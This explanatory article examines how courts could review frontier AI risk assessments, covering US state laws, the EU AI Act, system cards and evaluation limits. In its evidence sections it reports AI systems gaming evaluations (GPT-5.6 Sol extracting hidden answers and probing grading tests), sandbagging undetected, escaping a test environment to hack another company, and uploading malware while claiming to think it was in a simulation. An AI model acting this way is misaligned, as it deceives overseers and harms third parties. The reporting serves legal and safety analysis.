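# Judicial review of pre-deployment risk assessments for frontier AI

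## How a company's risk assessment can come before a court

Judicial review of pre-deployment risk assessments for frontier AI is the role that courts play, or could play, in checking what AI companies conclude about the dangers of their most capable models before releasing them. Several laws now require companies to make these assessments and report on them. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether any such assessment was adequate, so predicting what a judge would do requires reasoning from related areas of law.

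A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) limited the term to models with broad training and many possible uses that could have severely dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" matters because much of what they proposed has to happen before anyone knows what a given model can do. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested the computing power used in training as a first way to identify frontier models. Some laws have since used training computing power to define which models they cover.

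The developer, the company that trains a frontier model and decides whether to release it, writes the risk assessment. This is a documented judgement of what serious harm the model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards suffice. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the result to determine whether and how a company releases a model. The safety case, already common in nuclear power and aviation, is a particularly demanding form of assessment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In one of the paper's sketches, the developer has to show that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The figure is illustrative, but a judge might one day have to review a claim of this kind. A safety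 framework, by contrast, contains the developer's published rules for assessing risk across all its frontier models and for responding when a model crosses a danger threshold.

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker reads the result and decides. The decision-maker may be the company's own board or a regulator, and the difference matters a great deal legally.

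### What judges do when they review a decision

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body's decision was lawful. In November 2025, for example, 22 state attorneys general asked a court to stop the US Environmental Protection Agency from ending a solar-energy funding programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2025). They argued that the agency had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions. A judge can rule on that argument without deciding whether solar subsidies are a good idea.

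An invented case is the easiest way to explain the remaining terms. Suppose a state agency that licenses AI approved a model because the developer's assessment concluded that the model could not help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. A residents' group then sued the agency.

In procedural review, the judge would check that the agency considered what it had to consider and took the steps the law requires, such as obtaining an outside test report if the statute calls for one. In substantive review, the judge would also ask whether the test results support the agency's conclusion or whether the model meets the legal safety standard. The two overlap in practice. A judge who faults the agency for failing to explain an awkward test result is criticizing its reasoning process, but she could hardly have found that flaw without reading the results.

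The standard of review determines how closely the judge examines the agency's decision. Under the usual American standard, arbitrary-and-capricious review, the approval would stand if the agency had considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally. Deference means that the judge accepts the agency's reasonable judgement, for example that a trial with forty volunteers was large enough, even if she would have asked for a hundred.

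It is easy to overstate the importance here of *Chevron* deference, which often comes up in American debates about AI regulation. The doctrine required courts to accept an expert agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, warned that judges would now have to analyse highly technical specifics in areas where they may lack expertise. But *Chevron* applied only to the meaning of statutes. Whether a model can help someone grow a virus is a question of fact, and the Court left in place the separate, deferential review of agencies' factual findings. *Chevron* also applied only to federal agencies reading federal law. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* makes this point about SB 1047, a California bill that proposed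 a state regulator for frontier models, and it holds equally for the state frontier AI laws passed since.

The residents' group would also need standing, the legal interest a person must show before a court will hear the case. A person who fell ill after a user of the model released the virus would have standing, but a general worry about AI probably would not be enough. If the group won, the judge's possible remedies would be to set the approval aside (vacatur), send it back for the agency to decide again (remand), or both.

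### Why there may be no decision to review

The invented case includes a licensing agency, but most real laws on frontier AI do not provide for one. In the United States, the duties come mainly from state law. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, by Jonathan Tam, summarises California's law as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A developer can meet these duties without obtaining approval for what it publishes or reports. So when a company concludes that its model is safe enough and releases it, the company has made a judgement with large consequences for the public, but no public body has made a decision that a court could be asked to review.

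Adding a private reviewer does not by itself open a company's risk assessment to judicial review. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six technology companies agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Auditors and board members are private persons whom the company appoints, so if they approve a poor assessment, their approval is still a private decision outside judicial review. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 raise the same difficulty, unless a public authority makes its own decision based on them.

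The federal government's position is less clear. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for cooperation on AI and cybersecurity, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. On that reading, there is no federal approval to challenge. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) describes the order as resting on broad executive discretion and meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system, under a framework that the government had not published, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

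If Conner's description is right, officials in practice decide whether some models are released, and the claim that no public body approves anything is too simple. Courts might still be unable to review those decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges generally review only an agency's final action, and an informal signal under an unpublished framework may not qualify. A developer may also prefer not to sue because it wants the government's goodwill for its next model.

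### Four routes to a courtroom

An assessment can nonetheless reach a judge in four ways, and they put quite different questions to her.

One route is a challenge to a regulator's decision about an assessment, which is judicial review in the sense defined above. If the regulator rejects an assessment or fines the developer, the developer sues the regulator. If the regulator accepts the assessment, the claimant is more likely to be a competitor or someone the model puts at risk. In both cases, the claimant asks the judge to annul the decision or order the regulator to make it again. The European Union is the obvious place for such a case, because the European Commission supervises the developers of the largest models under the EU's AI Act and can fine them. In the United States, this route mostly depends on Congress passing new legislation. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills would introduce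 pre-deployment evaluations and powers to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

In an enforcement suit, a public authority sues the developer for breaking a law. California did this on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither requires a prior decision by a regulator. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California argues the potential harm from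 unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a highly substantive question for a judge. It also reports that part of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

A court that defers to an agency is respecting the legislature's choice to let that agency decide certain things. A developer has no comparable authority, so its risk assessment is one party's evidence, and the judge or jury may believe the other side's expert instead. Each side in a suit against a company can also demand internal documents and question the engineers who ran the tests, whereas a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the record the agency had.

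None of this guarantees that the court will examine the risk assessment closely. The authority that sues carries the burden of proof, so if the experts disagree and the judge cannot tell who is right, the company wins even if the judge gives it no deference. The judge can also enforce only the duties that the law contains. If a statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, the judge compares the company's conduct with the framework, and a company that fully followed a weak framework may well have complied with the statute. But if a statute forbids the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the judge has to decide whether the model's risk is unreasonable.

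The developer can also sue the state over the law itself. (Americans call this "judicial review" too, since the judge is testing an act of the legislature.) In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general and asked a federal court to block a state law that requires, among other things, impact assessments for AI systems used in areas such as hiring and lending. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out the constitutional arguments, including that the law forces the company to speak. The judge in such a case decides whether the state may require assessments, and need not read any of them. A ruling for the developer would remove the duty for everyone the law covers. A ruling on one statute can also affect others. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is separately fighting a California law on the disclosure of training data,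 and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad appeal ruling in that case could undermine the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York.

Finally, third parties can sue the developer over harm that has already happened or over a danger that has not yet caused any. Suing is easier for someone who has been injured, because she has standing and can seek damages. The court then considers whether the developer took reasonable care, and the risk assessment serves as evidence of what the company knew. A candid assessment that named the danger in advance could therefore hurt the company more than a vague one.

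People who sue before any disaster has happened have to explain why they are entitled to sue. Four nonprofit groups brought such a suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking a judge to bar five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. According to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with immediate harms from the companies' models. The groups are trying to present a danger to everybody as a loss of their own. Lawyers who discussed such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about them.

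### What counts as evidence of how judges would act

No court has ruled directly on the issue, so a forecast has to draw on several kinds of material. The statutes deserve the most weight because they set out what the developer must do and who may sue. They leave open how strictly a judge would read terms that no court has yet applied to an AI model, especially "reasonable." The assessments are useful for a narrower purpose. They show whether a developer's claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, which is a precondition for substantive review, but not how a judge would review them.

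Court decisions on older risks, such as chemicals or nuclear plants, are the best evidence of how judges handle technical disagreement. But most of them reviewed a public body's decision, and a judge who deferred to a nuclear regulator might see no reason to defer to OpenAI. Cases about assessments that organisations wrote about themselves are closer in that respect, though the hazards in them are usually far better understood than those of a frontier model. Free-speech rulings bear on whether a state can require an assessment at all, and they carry real authority where a higher court has made them, but they give little guidance on whether a particular assessment was good enough.

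The lawsuits of 2026 support few conclusions yet. A complaint contains one side's allegations and is good evidence mainly of which legal theories competent lawyers think are worth trying. Even an early order granting or denying an injunction would rest on a provisional view of the facts.

Empirical studies of courts can show whether public bodies behave differently when they expect a judge to check their work, which single rulings cannot show. But parties tend to settle the clear cases, so the ones that reach judgment are not a fair sample of all decisions, and results about agencies may not apply to companies. Reform proposals are the weakest guide to what courts will do, since they describe rules that nobody has adopted. Some also come partly from people with a stake in the rules. For example, contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and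 Microsoft. Proposals can still show where a law might add a public decision, which a judge could then review, to a process that now mostly runs inside the company.

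## What a frontier AI risk assessment claims, and what a judge could check

Developers publish their risk assessments in two main forms. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. A risk report covers several models and presents an argument about how much danger they pose, one threat at a time. Both mix measurements with forecasts and opinions, sometimes in the same paragraph, and a judge could check the measurements far more easily than the rest.

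### From threat scenario to release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because the company had to explain both why the model was dangerous and why OpenAI was releasing it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks.

The reasoning starts with threat scenarios, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm. In biology, the High level concerns a novice making a known pathogen, and the Critical level concerns an expert making a new one. The cyber scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. OpenAI also considers attacks that Astra might start on its own, without a malicious user.

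Developers use capability tests in place of these scenarios because nobody can safely test whether a novice could start an epidemic. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Astra scored 55.78%, which OpenAI compared with its estimate that a virologist at the 80th percentile would score 31%. Astra passed OpenAI's benchmark on three of the four tests at this level (one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct), so OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

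The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a written description, which a model meets if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without guidance. But Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether the two findings conflict depends on what "hardened" means, and a less cautious company could have cited Irregular's result to keep its model below Critical.

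OpenAI's safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring it for unauthorised actions, and restricting who can use its strongest cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not quantify the remaining risk, but says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its leaders approved the release after an internal committee studied a Safeguards Report. Only a summary of the report is public.

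Anthropic sets out more of its reasoning as explicit argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, begins with the threat of sabotage by an AI system and then makes numbered claims, the first about what to expect given experience with earlier models. The conclusion is a verbal rating. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its risk rating for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

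### Four kinds of claim

Most claims in these documents fall into four kinds, and an outsider would need different things to test each kind. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's assessment of Astra.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported result | Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions | The questions, the answers, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model |
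| Inference | Astra scored below the threshold on four design tests, so it is not Critical in biology | Evidence that the tests track the danger, and an expert able to dispute it |
| Prediction | Refusals, blocks and bans will hinder attackers, who would need repeated help | Records of misuse after release, and a forecast precise enough to fail |
| Judgement of acceptability | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A standard from outside the company for how much risk is too much |

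Reported results are the easiest to check, and they are sometimes wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. A court could detect an error like that through ordinary document requests and an expert who reruns the test.

Inferences take more argument to check, but not always more scientific knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its risk rating partly by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low in alignment risk. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes that decision, pointing out that Opus 4.8 had become easier to manipulate when operating a computer. A judge needs no training in computer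 science to understand that a model may be no more capable than the last one and still be easier to misuse. A mistake in the first rating also carries over to every later model that relies on it.

Predictions are harder to check because the evidence comes only after the decision. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol, but it cautions that use outside the company will differ. A judge could ask whether the forecast was sensible when OpenAI made it. She could not easily conclude that later events had disproved it, because a promise of "friction" for attackers can hold even if some of them succeed.

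A verbal rating of acceptable risk leaves little to check, as a minor correction by Anthropic shows. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match a later section (Anthropic, 2026). The original wording was apparently a drafting error, but a reader could have found it only by comparing the two sections, because no measurement corresponds to either rating.

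### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a reported result can depend on a judgement. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and generally at fewer of the longer ones. The measure matters for risk because it gives a rough idea of how much work, including AI research, a model could do unaided.

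Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The interval then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

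None of these rules is plainly correct. If METR scores a cheating attempt as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. If it scores the attempt as a success, it credits the model with work it did not do, although skill at breaking into test software is itself worrying in a model that might attack other people's systems. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

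If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a developer could report 11.3 hours and avoid them. A judge could ask whether the developer chose its scoring rule before seeing the results, and whether it disclosed what the other rules gave, without deciding which rule was best. METR would pass because it used its standard rule and published the alternatives, but there would still be no reliable measurement. The outcome might then depend on who had to prove that the model was above or below 40 hours.

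### What the tests can miss

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Refusals also lower the scores. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% benchmark, but it had declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. For tests of the more dangerous design skills, OpenAI also used a version of the model without the usual refusals.

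A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. But high scores can also mislead. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had supplied and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI then built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

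Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without being caught.

A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it believed it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious software package to a public website. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and found the model's actions consistent with knowing this. If a developer's case for safety depends on good behaviour in tests, a judge would want to know how the model behaved when it had no reason to suspect a test.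 The critic of the Opus 4.8 card cites the model's awareness of testing as one reason the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence".

Much of the best evidence stays with the developer. OpenAI shares its detailed biological scenarios only with selected outsiders, because they could help an attacker. Anthropic redacted text in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons and to protect commercially sensitive information, though its internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers could see the full version. These reasons may be good, but withholding evidence leaves the public dependent on a company to find its own mistakes. According to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed by the company, in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse.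 Readers of its earlier assessments would have had little chance of discovering the gap.

Outside testers do not fully solve this. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A judge who can order disclosure in an enforcement suit could be in a stronger position than METR was.

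### Twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria

A safety framework should set out in advance what a worrying test result means and what the company will do about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far twelve companies' frameworks do this. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process, with the four areas weighted equally. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two colleagues then reviewed all the scores.

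Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score any company received on each criterion would reach only 54%.

For a judge, the frameworks' wording matters more than their total scores. Most of the frameworks defined danger in phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. None set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left important decisions, including whether to pause development, to the companies' discretion. A court would struggle to find a breach of such a promise.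 Anthropic's commitment to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals would be easier to enforce, because a missed deadline is easy to prove.

The percentages rate published frameworks, not the safety of the companies, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them had co-written the earlier proposal that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The findings about vague language are more reliable than the rankings because anyone can look up the quoted words. But Anthropic has since replaced the framework they scored, so a litigant would have to check the current text.

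### What a safety case would add

A safety case, a structured argument for safety, would make the developer write down how its conclusion depends on these tests, but it would not improve the tests.

A safety case for OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology might rest on four premises: an expert attacker would mainly need help with creative ideas and pathogen design; four tests measure the relevant skills; Astra scored below the threshold on all four; and the testers had drawn out its real ability. It would follow that Astra cannot give an expert the kind of help that OpenAI fears. OpenAI calls the first premise a hypothesis. It also admits that thresholds for three of the tests were difficult to set, and it chose preliminary ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. With the argument laid out this way, a judge can see which expert she needs to hear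 from and what happens to the conclusion if that expert disagrees with OpenAI.

Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. OpenAI could not use one for cyberattacks, because Astra has the ability. A safety case for cyberattacks would need to argue either that safeguards will prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument). Alignment arguments are the most vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested.

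Anthropic has come close to this format. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report for the company on misalignment risk and published it alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR. METR has also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it, but does not fault how Anthropic presented the evidence.

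A generalist judge could understand that objection without rerunning any tests. If a public agency had relied on Anthropic's argument, a court might send the decision back because the agency had overlooked a relevant factor. It would not have to decide how much acceleration is dangerous.

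## What the laws on frontier AI require, and who can enforce them

A judge can hear an objection like METR's only if a law gives someone a claim that depends on the risk assessment. American state laws on frontier AI do this indirectly. They mainly require large developers to write their own safety rules, follow them, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. They don't limit how dangerous a model may be or require anyone's approval before its release. The EU's AI Act demands more, because developers must reduce the risks they find and the European Commission can investigate whether they have.

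The last two rows of the table cover texts that state legislatures passed but that are not law today. These texts contain the clearest safety standards in the table.

| Law | Duty to assess and publish | Safety standard for the model | Approval before release | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Standard of review in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Follow own framework; publish it, with summaries of assessments | None | None | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | None |
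| New York RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | As in California | None | None, but developer must file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | None | None, but developer must file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
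| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | None for developers | None | None | No penalty for developers | None |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; no general duty to publish the assessment | Mitigation required, but no level fixed | None, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unlimited jurisdiction, for fines only |
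| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Assess; publish a redacted safety protocol | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Attorney General; 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; court orders | None |
| First RAISE text, replaced March 2026 | Test and keep detailed records; publish a redacted safety protocol | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Attorney General; $10 million, then $30 million; court orders | None |

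The last column is nearly empty because the state laws rely on enforcement suits against companies, and those suits involve no decision by a public body that a judge could review.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack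 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must describe how it assesses models, follow that description, and publish summaries of those assessments by the day it releases a new model. The law does not separately require the developer to assess each model before release.

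The summaries can form part of a system card, so one like OpenAI's card for Astra could satisfy the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must keep the originals for five years. An attorney general could demand those originals in a lawsuit. Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models stay confidential. The developer sends summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

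A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 sets no standard for judging the justification. This wording apparently allows a developer to relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the revised framework three weeks later. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its assessment at release, and that summary could be misleading if it implied that the old threshold still applied.

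SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably offers the best chance of a court ruling on the substance of a risk assessment. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely but unreasonably called a model safe would not be exempt. To decide what was reasonable, a judge would have to look at what the company's tests had found.

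Suppose a developer had reported only the lowest of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number would be true, but leaving out the others could mislead readers about how uncertain the estimate was. An attorney general could argue this without proving which number was right. A rating such as "very low" would be much harder to challenge, because she would first have to establish what "very low" means. SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the exception applies, which could decide a close case.

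A court might also review a framework's substance when deciding whether to impose the penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". A framework that omitted thresholds would clearly fail. But if a framework used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a judge could either require enough detail for a reader to check whether the company had kept its promise or accept any description at all.

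Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, and penalties for several could add up. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including the ban on misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, add the exception for reasonable statements, and remove assessments of internal use from public disclosure.

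National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) concludes that private parties cannot sue over a breach of SB 53, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. That is the natural reading, but SB 53 is less explicit than the New York and Illinois laws, which expressly deny a private right of action. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek its civil penalty, but it leaves rights under other laws intact. A claimant might therefore try to use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under California's general unfair business practices law, though it is an open question whether a court would allow this.

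SB 53 also has gaps in coverage. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definitions help explain why. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information.

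Supporters of SB 53 might answer that its purpose was to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the approach on these grounds. In its account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law clearly leaves that design to companies, but its provisions for verification are weaker. Officials receive summaries, incident reports and tips from whistleblowers, but SB 53 itself gives them no power to enter a company, run tests on a model or order a developer to improve its safeguards.

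### The release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a substantive standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the bill as a prior version of SB 53. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required reasonable care and listed factors for judging it, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those for similar models. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

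New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a penalty, so a judge might have had to decide whether a particular model could stay on the market.

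The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, classified this ban as strict liability, meaning liability regardless of how careful the developer was. That classification has some basis, since a developer that tested carefully could still have broken the ban if its model was unreasonably dangerous. But to decide whether a danger was "unreasonable", a court would normally have to weigh it against the model's benefits and the cost of better safeguards, and careful testing would have been relevant evidence. The text would have forced a court to examine the assessment, but it set no standard for judging it and no probability of disaster above which a risk became unreasonable.

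The ban did not survive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first text and substitutes rules close to California's, effective from January 2027. (The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March, so the ban may technically have been in force for eight days.)

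The final act also dropped some less conspicuous provisions that would have mattered in court. The first text required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to give the Attorney General the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. It also defined a protocol as one whose protections would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. Under the final version, a framework only has to document how the developer manages risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

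Some changes were stricter on developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the first text counted harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities. The final version covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute", which should be easier to show. It also punishes unreasonable misleading statements even if the developer did not know they were misleading, whereas the first text required knowledge.

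New York's law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. California's law lacks those words, which could help an attorney general challenge a vague framework. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will collect disclosure statements, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one. The requirement resembles a licence, though the statement mainly covers ownership, addresses and contacts. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

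The office can also make rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more about safety. Its fines and rules would be decisions of a public body, so a developer could seek judicial review of them. A judge would consider whether the office had the power to demand certain information and had acted rationally, but probably not whether a model was safe.

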